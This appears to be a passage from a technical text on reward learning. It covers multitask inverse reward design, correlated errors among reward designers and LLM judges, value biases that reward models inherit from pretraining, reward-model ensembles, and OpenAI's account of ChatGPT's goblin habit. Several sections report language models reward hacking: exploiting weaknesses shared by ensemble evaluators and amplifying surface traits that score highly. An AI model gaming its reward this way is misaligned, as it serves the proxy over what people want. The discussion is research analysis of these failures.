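The simplest way to combine two rewards is to add them, but the sum can produce behaviour that neither reward would produce alone. In one of the paper's examples, the two rewards lead the robot to different states that share a feature, but their sum leads it to a third state without that feature.

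*Multitask Inverse Reward Design*, or MIRD, mixes behaviour instead. Like inverse reward design, it assumes that a proxy produces good behaviour in the training environment, but it treats the two proxies as if they were written for two different tasks. With one reward that favours cake and another that favours toast, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random number $b$ between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. For each one, use the cake reward with probability $b$ and the toast reward otherwise.
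3. Find the single reward that best explains the whole set, using maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method from the gridworld.
4. Keep that reward as one sample, and start again with a new $b$.

If seven of ten trajectories end in cake and three in toast, the inferred reward makes cake somewhat better than toast. Krasheninnikov and colleagues drew $b$ in their experiments from a distribution that favours the extremes, with about 41% of draws below 0.1 or above 0.9. Many of the sampled rewards therefore reproduce the behaviour of one input almost exactly, and the rest are compromises.

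### A guarantee tied to the worse input

Step 3 matches the average features of the simulated trajectories. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the average features under the two inputs, and a fraction $b$ of the trajectories come from input 1, the features under the inferred reward are

$$F = b\,F_1 + (1-b)\,F_2$$

Because the true reward is a weighted sum of features, the true return from following the inferred reward is the same mixture of the two inputs' true returns. A mixture of two numbers cannot be lower than the smaller one, so the worst true return from any sampled reward equals the true return of the worse input. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe this as the best possible bound for following a reward from a combined distribution.

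The guarantee offers little protection if one input is gamed. Suppose one input is the honest vacuum reward, which earns 10, and the other is the gamed reward from version (c), which earns −2. The guarantee is then −2, which is worse than the 0 a robot would earn by never leaving its dock. If MIRD weights the two inputs equally, its sampled rewards earn 4 on average, less than half of what the honest reward earns alone. Both figures fall further as the exploit gets more harmful, with no lower bound.

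The guarantee also holds only in the environment where the robot simulated the trajectories. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour there may produce different behaviour elsewhere, as with the lava that was missing from the training map. Nor does the guarantee cover a robot that maximises the average of the sampled rewards, because the behaviour that does best on average may not be a mixture of the behaviours that the input rewards produce.

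### Treating each weight as a possible mistake

A variant called MIRD-IF (for "independent features") assumes that each weight in each input has some chance of being wrong, independently of the same weight in the other input. If such errors are rare, at least one of the two values is probably right wherever the inputs differ. The variant therefore builds every reward that takes each weight from one input or the other, and simulates trajectories from all of them. The remaining steps are the same.

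Combining the inputs covers the case in which both are wrong about different things, but a combination can be worse than either input. Suppose one engineer rewards the vacuum with 1 per gram of dust and −1 per minute of noise, and another uses 4 and −4. The two rewards express the same preference on different scales, so under both the robot cleans once and earns 10. But one combination gives 4 per gram and −1 per minute, under which the robot cleans three times and earns −2.

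### Cake, toast or pasta

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared MIRD, its variant and five simpler methods in a small simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into dough, then dough into cake or avocado toast. It can also turn flour directly into pasta. These steps are irreversible, so flour made into dough can't be used for pasta.

The robot chooses actions with a planner that tries to keep its options open. In state $s$, it picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

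$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r\left[\max\left(Q_r(s,\varnothing) - Q_r(s,a),\,0\right)\right]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward after the action. The second term is a penalty for lost opportunities. For each sampled reward $r$, it compares the best the robot could still achieve after the action with the best it could achieve after doing nothing ($\varnothing$). $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The planner applies the penalty only when it picks an action, so the robot can start on a recipe and stop before a step that would rule out something valuable.

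The table shows the main results. The inputs list the rewards for cake, toast and pasta in that order.

| Inputs | Behaviour the criterion calls for | MIRD | MIRD-IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), judged on support for unseen rewards | Keep the flour | Makes dough | Keeps the flour |
| The same, judged on informativeness | Make dough | Makes dough | Keeps the flour |
| (0.1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) | Make cake | Makes cake | Makes cake |

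The top two rows describe the same experiment with opposite criteria for success, so no method can pass both tests. *Support for unseen rewards* means that the distribution should include every combination of the inputs' weights. One of these is (0, 0, 1), under which Alice wants only pasta, so the robot should save the flour. *Informativeness* means that where the inputs lead to the same behaviour, the distribution should too. Neither input alone would lead the robot to make pasta, so it should make the dough, which is useful for both cake and toast.

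The kitchen has no stated true reward, so the experiment cannot show which criterion is better. The answer depends on how the input rewards are wrong. If one of them is correct, MIRD loses nothing by ruling out pasta. But if the cake reward overvalues cake and the toast reward overvalues toast, Alice may want pasta, and MIRD has already used the flour needed to make it.

In the last row, a person wrote one reward for cake and the robot inferred the other from a cake already in the kitchen. Only the method that multiplies normal likelihoods failed to bake another cake. Its distribution for the value of cake had a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71. This left a 22% chance that Alice dislikes cake, so the planner avoided baking.

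In another experiment, one input rewarded only toast, with a value of 1, and the other rewarded only cake, with values from 0.01 to 0.7. The robot was supposed to make dough and then wait. Adding the rewards always led it to make toast, because toast had the higher value. The robot was least likely to make toast with MIRD and its variant, though it sometimes did nothing because the inferred value of dough was negative.

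### When both inputs share a mistake

Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that informativeness may be a problem if both input rewards agree on undesirable behaviour. In their example of its benefits, both rewards lead a household robot to wash dishes with soap, so every reward in the MIRD distribution does too, and the robot need not waste anyone's time by asking about soap. But if both rewards lead a robot vacuum to tip out its bag, the robot will not ask about that either, even though asking could have exposed the mistake.

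The variant has the same weakness when both inputs share a wrong weight. Suppose Alice hates pasta, but both inputs give it a value of 1. All four combinations then give pasta a value of 1, and the robot saves the flour for a meal she would refuse. Because the two values match, the robot has no conflict to signal that something is wrong, as when three gamed homes agreed in the worked example.

### Rewards designed one environment at a time

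Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the multiplication that Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoid. Designers often tune one reward for several environments at once, and a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one environment can spoil it in another. In *independent reward design*, the designer writes a separate proxy $\tilde\theta_i$ for each environment $M_i$. The robot then infers a single true reward $\theta$ from all $N$ of them:

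$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, M_{1:N}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i)$$

Each factor comes from inverse reward design. Multiplying the factors assumes that the proxies are independent given the true reward, so that a mistake in one environment doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely.

If that holds, each environment can fill gaps left by the others. For example, a second map may have the lava that the first lacks. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that combining sources can reduce the ambiguity about which reward explains the data.

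Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people who designed rewards for grid maps and 60 who designed them for a robot arm working near a person and a vase. Independent design took 51% less time on average than tuning a single reward for all environments, and gave 70% less regret in new environments. In follow-up studies, it helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. The two methods did about equally well when maps contained only two types or all five.

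These are good results for sound proxies, but they barely test the independence assumption. The participants saw the path the robot was supposed to take, so they could not misunderstand the task. Each participant also designed the rewards for all of their environments. In ordinary use, a designer who misunderstands the task would probably repeat the error in every environment.

### Two designers and one template

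A small calculation illustrates the effect of a repeated error. Suppose two designers write rewards for the robot vacuum, and the weight on dust can be either 1 or 4. The true weight is 1, and the robot is initially 90% sure of this. As before, it cleans once at a weight of 1 and three times at 4. Whichever weight is true, the right choice yields 12 more reward than the wrong one. If $\beta$, the designer's assumed skill, is 0.116, the model implies that each designer picks the right weight 80% of the time.

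Both designers start from the same template, written for a dusty workshop, and leave its weight of 4 unchanged. A robot that treats their rewards as independent quadruples the odds in favour of a weight of 4, once for each designer. It then plans with the average weight, following Ratner and colleagues.

| Copies counted as independent | Probability that the weight is 4 | Average weight | Passes | True reward |
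|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 1.9 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 64% | 2.9 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 88% | 3.6 | 3 | −2 |

With one copy, the robot's prior is strong enough to prevent the mistake. The second copy adds no information about the household, but it halves the true reward the robot earns. Even the first copy should change the probability from 10% only if the template's author had such a household in mind. MIRD would do worse with two copies because it doesn't use the robot's prior. Both of its inputs make the robot clean three times, so every reward it samples would too.

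A standard correction replaces the number of sources $n$ with an effective number, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Two designers who copy the same template have a correlation of 1, so they count as one designer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured such correlations among language models that judge which of two answers is better. Ten models had an average correlation of 0.21 and counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right more than 90% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.4 judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of nine models, which were all wrong on about 5% of items. If their errors were independent, all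 nine would almost never be wrong on the same item.

Sources can share errors even when different organisations built them. Hossain and colleagues could measure this because they had examples with trusted answers. An engineer with only two matching rewards cannot tell whether the designers copied a template or independently got the weight right.

### Small errors in the model of the human

A shared error can also come from the learner, since every method that infers a reward from behaviour assumes some model of how people act on their preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how accurate that model must be.

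In the worst case, a learner can infer a very wrong reward even when its model of the demonstrator is almost perfectly accurate. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, Hong and colleagues construct a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, but for whom the squared error between the true and inferred rewards is more than half the largest possible. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner is given a single choice of 1, from which it infers that the person likes high numbers. In fact the person likes low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so small that the person's overall behaviour hardly differs from the model, but it contains the only demonstrated choice.

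Hong and colleagues consider this construction too contrived to be likely in practice. They prove a more encouraging result under an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards, by at least an amount $c$, as the reward parameters change. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises cannot become attractive again as it rises further. Then, on average over possible demonstrations,

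$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi\right)\right]$$

$\hat\theta$ is the inferred reward and $\theta^*$ is the true one. The right-hand side measures how far the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ departs from the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$ in the situations the person visits. The left-hand side is a squared error, so halving the guaranteed error requires reducing that departure to a quarter.

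The assumption can fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. In their experiments, however, the reward error shrank as the assumed model approached the demonstrator's behaviour. This held for simulated demonstrators who overestimated their control, cared too little about the future or were still learning the task, and for ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game.

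Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that the distance between two lists of reward parameters is a poor measure of error, because very close rewards can call for opposite behaviour, as with the agent on a line. Using a measure based on how rewards rank behaviours, they prove that even a tiny error in the assumed discount on future rewards, or in the assumed effects of actions on the environment, can make the inferred reward badly wrong. These are also worst cases, and Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of them, though the true reward would have to be among those that remain.

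Both papers study one inference at a time. A system that learns a shared reward prior would normally use the same model of people in every source task, and that model can have the same effect as the designers' template. In the landing game, people generally didn't account for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed skilled play would tend to infer landing pads too close to the middle, no matter how many players' data it pooled.

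## Reward models built on the same pretrained language model

The two vacuum designers in the previous section started from one template and repeated its error. Developers of reward models also start from templates. A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers, and developers rarely train one from nothing. They take a *pretrained* language model, which has already learned to predict a huge amount of text, and add a layer that outputs a score. They then train it further, or *fine-tune* it, on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, fine-tuning adjusts the scores so that

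$$P(y_1 \text{ is better than } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\right)}$$

fits the marked choices.

A single reward model may score summaries, medical advice and jokes. Each kind of request is a separate task, and some tasks have far more labelled preference pairs than others. Because training for every task starts from the same pretrained network, that network's biases can act as a shared prior across tasks, even though nobody specifies one explicitly.

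Reward models from different developers often start from the same family of pretrained models too. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, found that about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models, were built on Meta's Llama 3 family in December 2024. They also fine-tuned 40 models on the same preference data. The best model of each size scored 3% to 14% higher than the Llama model of similar size, so the choice of pretrained model affects a reward model's accuracy.

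### Fine-tuning as a kind of shrinkage

Like the meta-learned starting point that Xu and colleagues used, a pretrained start can act as a prior. A single weight $\theta$ is enough to show how. Suppose the preference data favour the value $y$ and the training loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}h(\theta-y)^2$, where $h$ is larger the more precisely the data determine the weight. Fine-tuning starts at the pretrained value $\theta_0$ and takes $k$ steps of size $\alpha$ down the slope of the loss. It ends at

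$$\theta_k = (1-B)\,y + B\,\theta_0, \qquad B = (1-\alpha h)^k$$

This has the same form as the shrinkage formula for the four homes, with the pretrained value in place of the shared mean. If $\alpha h$ is 0.001, the pretrained value has 37% of the influence after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. For a weight with a tenth as much evidence, the figures are 90% and 61%. If the data contain no evidence about a weight, $h$ is zero and fine-tuning leaves the weight at its pretrained value.

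In partial pooling, however, $B$ depends on the between-task variance, which a system can estimate from how much the tasks differ. In fine-tuning, $B$ depends on the step size and the length of training, which engineers usually choose for other reasons. If the pretrained model is a poor starting point for some tasks, its influence on them does not automatically weaken. The pretrained model is also a single network with no stated uncertainty, whereas a prior covers a range of possible rewards.

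A reward model built on a pretrained language model starts with the features that the network computes from text, and some of these make certain rewards easier to learn than others. It doesn't start with a pretrained reward, because the layer that produces the score is new and often begins with random numbers. The model uses the same parameters for all tasks instead of keeping a separate estimate for each, so fine-tuning on one kind of prompt can change the scores on another.

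### Ten reward models and two families

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pretrained language model underlying a reward model affects what the reward model values. Their method built on a search that Christian and several of the same colleagues had introduced in 2025. The search uses the reward model to score every token (a word or piece of a word) in the language model's vocabulary as a complete answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", so it is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

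The 2025 search covered ten reward models built on either Llama or Google's Gemma. The base model family accounted for 27% of the variation in how much pairs of models differed in their token rankings. One developer had used the same preference data to train two reward models, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

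To measure this difference, Christian and colleagues used dictionaries in which psychologists have sorted words by the values they express. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while *communion* words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. The ten models in the new test, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with slight variations in wording.

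When prompted for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt was for the worst thing. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. If the ranks followed normal distributions, a random draw from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

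A network may give a word high scores simply because the word is common in its training text. This bias would raise the word's rank under both positive and negative prompts, so it would not explain the reversal. It may explain some of the results from a second dictionary, which covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. All five categories differed between the families on the positive prompts, but only care clearly reversed on the negative ones.

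The Llama-based models' preference for agency is also only relative to the Gemma-based models. In a search over all the tokens that both families share, the ten highest-scoring tokens for a Llama-based model included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The top ten for a Gemma-based model included an average of five communion words and no agency words.

This comparison can't show by itself that the pretrained model is the cause, because it covers only ten models from five developers and the model families also differ in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than eight billion.

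### Tracing the difference to pretraining

Christian and colleagues next tested the language models themselves. They recorded the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. The pattern was the same as in the reward models, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions that had only been pretrained.

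They also compared whole vocabularies by treating the difference between two language models as a reward. The justification comes from the standard way of training a language model with a reward model. If training maximises the reward but penalises departures from the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the ideal result is

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\beta\, r(x,y)\right)$$

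where $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts. This resembles Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood. Read backwards, it gives a reward that would turn one model into another, which is the difference between their log-probabilities, up to a constant and a scale.

The raw difference is dominated by tokens that neither model would ever produce, so Christian and colleagues weight it by the average probability of the token:

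$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the token's probabilities under the first and second model. To check the measure, they trained a Gemma model to answer with ten words related to authority, and the measure recovered all ten. They then applied it to every pairing of instruction-trained Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models from 2 to 27 billion. With Gemma as the first model, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and "Love" was always one of the two lowest tokens out of about 85,500. The gap generally grew with the size of the models, so the size difference among the ten reward models is unlikely to explain the result.

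The formula for $\pi_r$ also shows how a bias can count twice. Suppose a pretrained model makes "love" three times as likely as "freedom", and a reward model built on it inherits a preference worth another factor of three. A language model trained from the same pretrained model will then make "love" nine times as likely as "freedom", because the penalty for departing from the pretrained model keeps the first factor and the reward multiplies it by the second. This resembles the robot that counted two copies of one template as independent evidence.

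*RewardBench 2* (2025), an updated version of RewardBench, reports that specific capabilities a language model gains from training after pretraining also appear to carry over to a reward model built on it.

An explicit prior doesn't remove these influences. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a reward model that reads $N$ example comparisons along with each new pair of answers. Its written prior is neutral between the two answers. For a pair whose first answer is marked as better, the ideal probability for that answer during training is

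$$\mu = \frac{1+N/\lambda}{2+N/\lambda}$$

where the designer sets $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the probability is 67% after one example and 94% after sixteen, so the prior's weight falls from two-thirds to one-ninth. Unlike a pretrained start, this prior is one that the designer can see and change. Hong, Tang and Wang also built on models that had only gone through pretraining, in order to avoid biased preferences from later stages. One of them was the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model in which Christian and colleagues found the agency pattern, so a neutral written prior can sit on top of an unwritten one that isn't neutral.

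### How much preference data it takes

In the experiment most relevant to data-poor tasks, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with identical settings and data. One dataset, Skywork, had about 77,000 preference pairs. They also took subsets of about 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback, a dataset that does not overlap with Skywork. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and searched the full vocabulary at each checkpoint.

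In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the first saved checkpoint. It narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, then levelled off and remained until training ended. As both models learned from the data, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families".

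The shrinkage formula suggests one reason why the curve falls quickly and then levels off. The influence of the initial weights fades within a few thousand steps where the data are informative but hardly fades elsewhere. Smaller updates late in training could also produce this curve.

The final gap depended much more on the amount of data than on its source. Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model based on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, had a stronger communion bias than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the Llama-based model did not narrow at all during the Skywork run, and it still differed from both other models at the largest amount of data.

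The gap was also striking in two reward models that Yang and colleagues trained in 2024 on more than 630,000 pairs. Their method includes a penalty that preserves the network's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases. In the formula, such a penalty would keep $B$ high no matter how long training lasts. The controlled runs were also constrained, because they used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Fine-tuning every weight might erase the bias with less data.

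*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in language models trained on human feedback. The models' values shifted a great deal early in training, but the base model and its pretraining data had more persistent effects than the choice of feedback dataset or training method.

These results are a reason for concern about tasks with only a few hundred marked pairs, although the smallest run used 13,000, so they don't show what happens with so few. The total number of pairs is also a poor guide to how many a particular task needs. Few of the 106,000 pairs can have been about whether freedom is better than love, and a much smaller set that addressed the question directly might have settled it. In the gridworld, two demonstrations were enough when they were relevant to the point where the tasks differed.

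The lasting difference is not evidence of an error. Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer to the question, and the experiments include no true reward for testing which family is closer to what people want. Where the two families disagree, at most one can be exactly right, but both could be acceptable. The pretrained model is also not a gamed source task, because it was trained to predict text and not on a reward that someone exploited. Starting from it would rarely count as negative transfer by the usual definition, because a reward model of this size trained from random weights on 13,000 pairs would probably be much worse at almost everything.

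A closer test would fine-tune two reward models from the same starting model on nearly the same data, but one model's labels for a well-documented task such as coding would favour answers that only look correct. It would then compare the two models' scores on a task with very few labelled pairs, using trusted judgements as the true reward. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) ran a related test in *Wrong the Same Way*. Shared parameters helped a wrongly rewarded answer to persist when many prompts accepted it, but their small network produced answers to multiplication problems rather than scoring answers.

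### Ensembles from different pretraining runs

If a reward model inherits errors from the pretrained language model it is built on, averaging several reward models built on different pretrained models (an *ensemble*) might cancel those errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) reports the classic experiment on this idea, which used language models that are now old and small.

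They pretrained five models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles faithfully.

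The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data like those used in fine-tuning, but they diverged when Eisenstein and colleagues used them to select answers. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, the score it gave rose by 2.21. The gain was 89% as large when scored by other models from the same pretraining run, and only 76% as large when scored by models from other runs. Reward models that share a pretraining run therefore tend to overrate the same answers, even when the runs differ only in their random seed.

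The table compares single reward models with averages of five. The win rate is how often a larger reward model scored the selected answer higher than an unselected one from the language model. The last column gives the larger reward model's score for answers produced after reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models and a weak penalty for departing from the original language model.

| Reward model used | Reddit summaries, win rate | Assistant, win rate | Assistant, score after reinforcement learning |
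|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% | −0.35 |
| Five from one pretraining run | 87.3% | 80.5% | 0.04 |
| Five from different pretraining runs | 90.0% | 81.6% | 1.22 |

Using different pretraining runs gave the best results in every column, and the advantage was largest under heavy optimisation. But heavy optimisation still lowered the quality of every version. With a penalty twice as strong, the scores in the last column would have been better, at 1.03, 1.50 and 1.75.

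The evaluator had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and might have shared their errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues also evaluated answers with a language model that had not been trained on those data. Ensembles again beat single models at selecting answers under this second evaluator, but the difference between the two kinds of ensemble was not statistically significant on the assistant task. The second evaluator also detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the first had.

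The ensemble did not remove some errors because all its members shared them. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers in the preference data. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about half of the answers were lists. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. The news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual mistakes.

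Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles behave far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their agreement then looks like certainty, as it did for the three gamed homes. The experiment can't separate the possible causes, because the five pretraining runs used the same architecture and text corpus, and all the reward models learned from the same preference data.

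### Combining reward models since 2023

Averaging reward models has good theoretical support. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gains from training on a proxy reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close enough, and derives how fast averaging brings an ensemble closer to the true reward. But averaging can't remove an error that all the members share.

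Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this limit in a simple formula. Suppose each of $J$ judges makes an error $c + u_j$, where $c$ is shared and the $u_j$ are independent and equally variable. Then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

Adding judges shrinks only the second part of the variance. Disagreement doesn't depend on $c$, so it can be low when the shared error is large. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no other calculation on the scores alone can detect a shared error. If every judge underrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as if the answer were that much worse and the judges were right. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence about quality.

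In one study, four judges were only about as useful as 1.5 independent ones. On school mathematics problems, where the correct answer is known, five judges choosing among 32 attempts picked a correct one 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, with an uncertainty interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points. The language model tested solved only 3% of the problems. No method of weighting the judges clearly beat a plain average.

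Using different model families may not be enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned from the average judgement of four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Its training collapsed late, just as it had when the model alone judged its answers. The model apparently found answers that exploited weaknesses common to all four evaluators. However, one of the four was the model itself, and all of them answered a yes-or-no question instead of being fine-tuned on preferences, so the result may not hold for ordinary reward models.

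Other researchers merge several networks into one, which takes less compute to run than an ensemble. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, copy parts of one fine-tuned language model into eight "experts", train them on preference data, and average their weights into a single reward model. With a base model of 1.1 billion parameters, most versions of this method generally led to better answers during reinforcement learning than ensembles of four reward models that differed only in their seeds, but quality still fell after reaching a peak. Merging may cancel mistakes that individual experts pick up in training, but all eight start as copies of the same network, and merging offers no obvious way to remove errors they inherited from it. Fu and Xue judged quality with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so their evaluation could miss errors that come from those data.

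## A chatbot habit that spread beyond the personality it was rewarded in

An error can also spread between tasks that never share a reward estimate, if one model learns to perform them all. Recent versions of ChatGPT developed a habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward applied only to responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose, but the creatures turned up in ordinary responses too. The harm was slight, and the only account of the training comes from OpenAI itself, but few such cases have been documented in widely used products.

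### How the habit came to light

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and OpenAI began checking its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" in a few responses asked for it to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't say how common the words were before, so they may have been rare to begin with.

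*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, defines a tic as a recurring expression with little connection to what the passage needs, so a rise in a word's use isn't enough to make it a tic. The review recommends comparing the word's use with other writing for similar purposes and readers. OpenAI later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

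The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Some of this gap was to be expected, because the Nerdy prompt asked for playful language.

OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher. A reward unaffected by the words would do so in about half. OpenAI does not report the number of datasets or the size of the score difference, so it is hard to tell how strong the incentive was.

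The Nerdy reward was misspecified because OpenAI wanted playful answers, not goblins in particular. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls this kind of error "feature-level exploitation", in which training amplifies a surface trait that correlates with high scores but does not improve the answer.

### The same proportional rise without the personality

OpenAI also tracked the creature words during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

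This is compatible with the heavy concentration in Nerdy responses. Suppose training adds an amount $\delta$ to the log-odds of a rare word. Its probability then changes by roughly a constant factor:

$$p_{\text{after}} \approx e^{\delta}\,p_{\text{before}}$$

If $\delta$ is the same with and without the prompt, both rates grow by the same factor. With $\delta = 1.1$, for example, a rate of 3% in Nerdy responses becomes 9%, and a rate of 0.04% elsewhere becomes 0.12%. Most of the new goblin mentions are in Nerdy responses, even though training changed the model in the same way everywhere.

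OpenAI concludes that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training. The parallel rise supports this but doesn't prove it, because some other part of the training could have raised both rates. A stronger test, which OpenAI doesn't report running, would train a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward and measure how often it mentions goblins.

### How reused outputs kept the habit going

According to OpenAI, the habit began during reinforcement learning. The reward favoured a playful style, and some high-scoring answers mentioned creatures, so the model mentioned them more often as training continued. OpenAI then reused some of the model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, and this made it even more likely to mention creatures. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

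A simple model shows why such a loop can outlast the reward that started it. Let $r_t$ be how often generation $t$ of the chatbot uses the word, and $h$ how often people do. A fraction $f$ of the fine-tuning examples come from the previous generation, and the reward makes the word $k$ times as common in those examples. If each new generation copies the rate in its examples, then

$$r_{t+1} = (1-f)\,h + f k\,r_t$$

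Suppose half the examples come from the previous model and the reward triples the word's frequency. If the word starts at the human rate, it is 5.75 times as common after three generations. If the developer then removes the reward, $k$ falls to 1, but the next generation still uses the word 3.4 times as often as people do, and the one after that uses it 2.2 times as often. Removing every model-written example that contains the word would end the excess in one generation, but would also remove the legitimate uses.

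OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of the training data. Retiring the personality reduced the number of mentions in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause, used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. In the simple model, reused examples alone can preserve an excess but not increase it. The faulty reward may therefore still have been active during part of GPT-5.5's training, or its fine-tuning data may have contained an unusually large share of creature examples.

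OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other animals unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request. The instruction hides the habit without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblin references.

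### Wrong reward or learned behaviour

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT learned its goblin habit under one reward, and the habit carried over through shared weights and reused data to responses that the reward never scored. A gamed reward spreads differently through a shared prior. The robot vacuum misbehaves in the target home because it pursues the wrong reward there.

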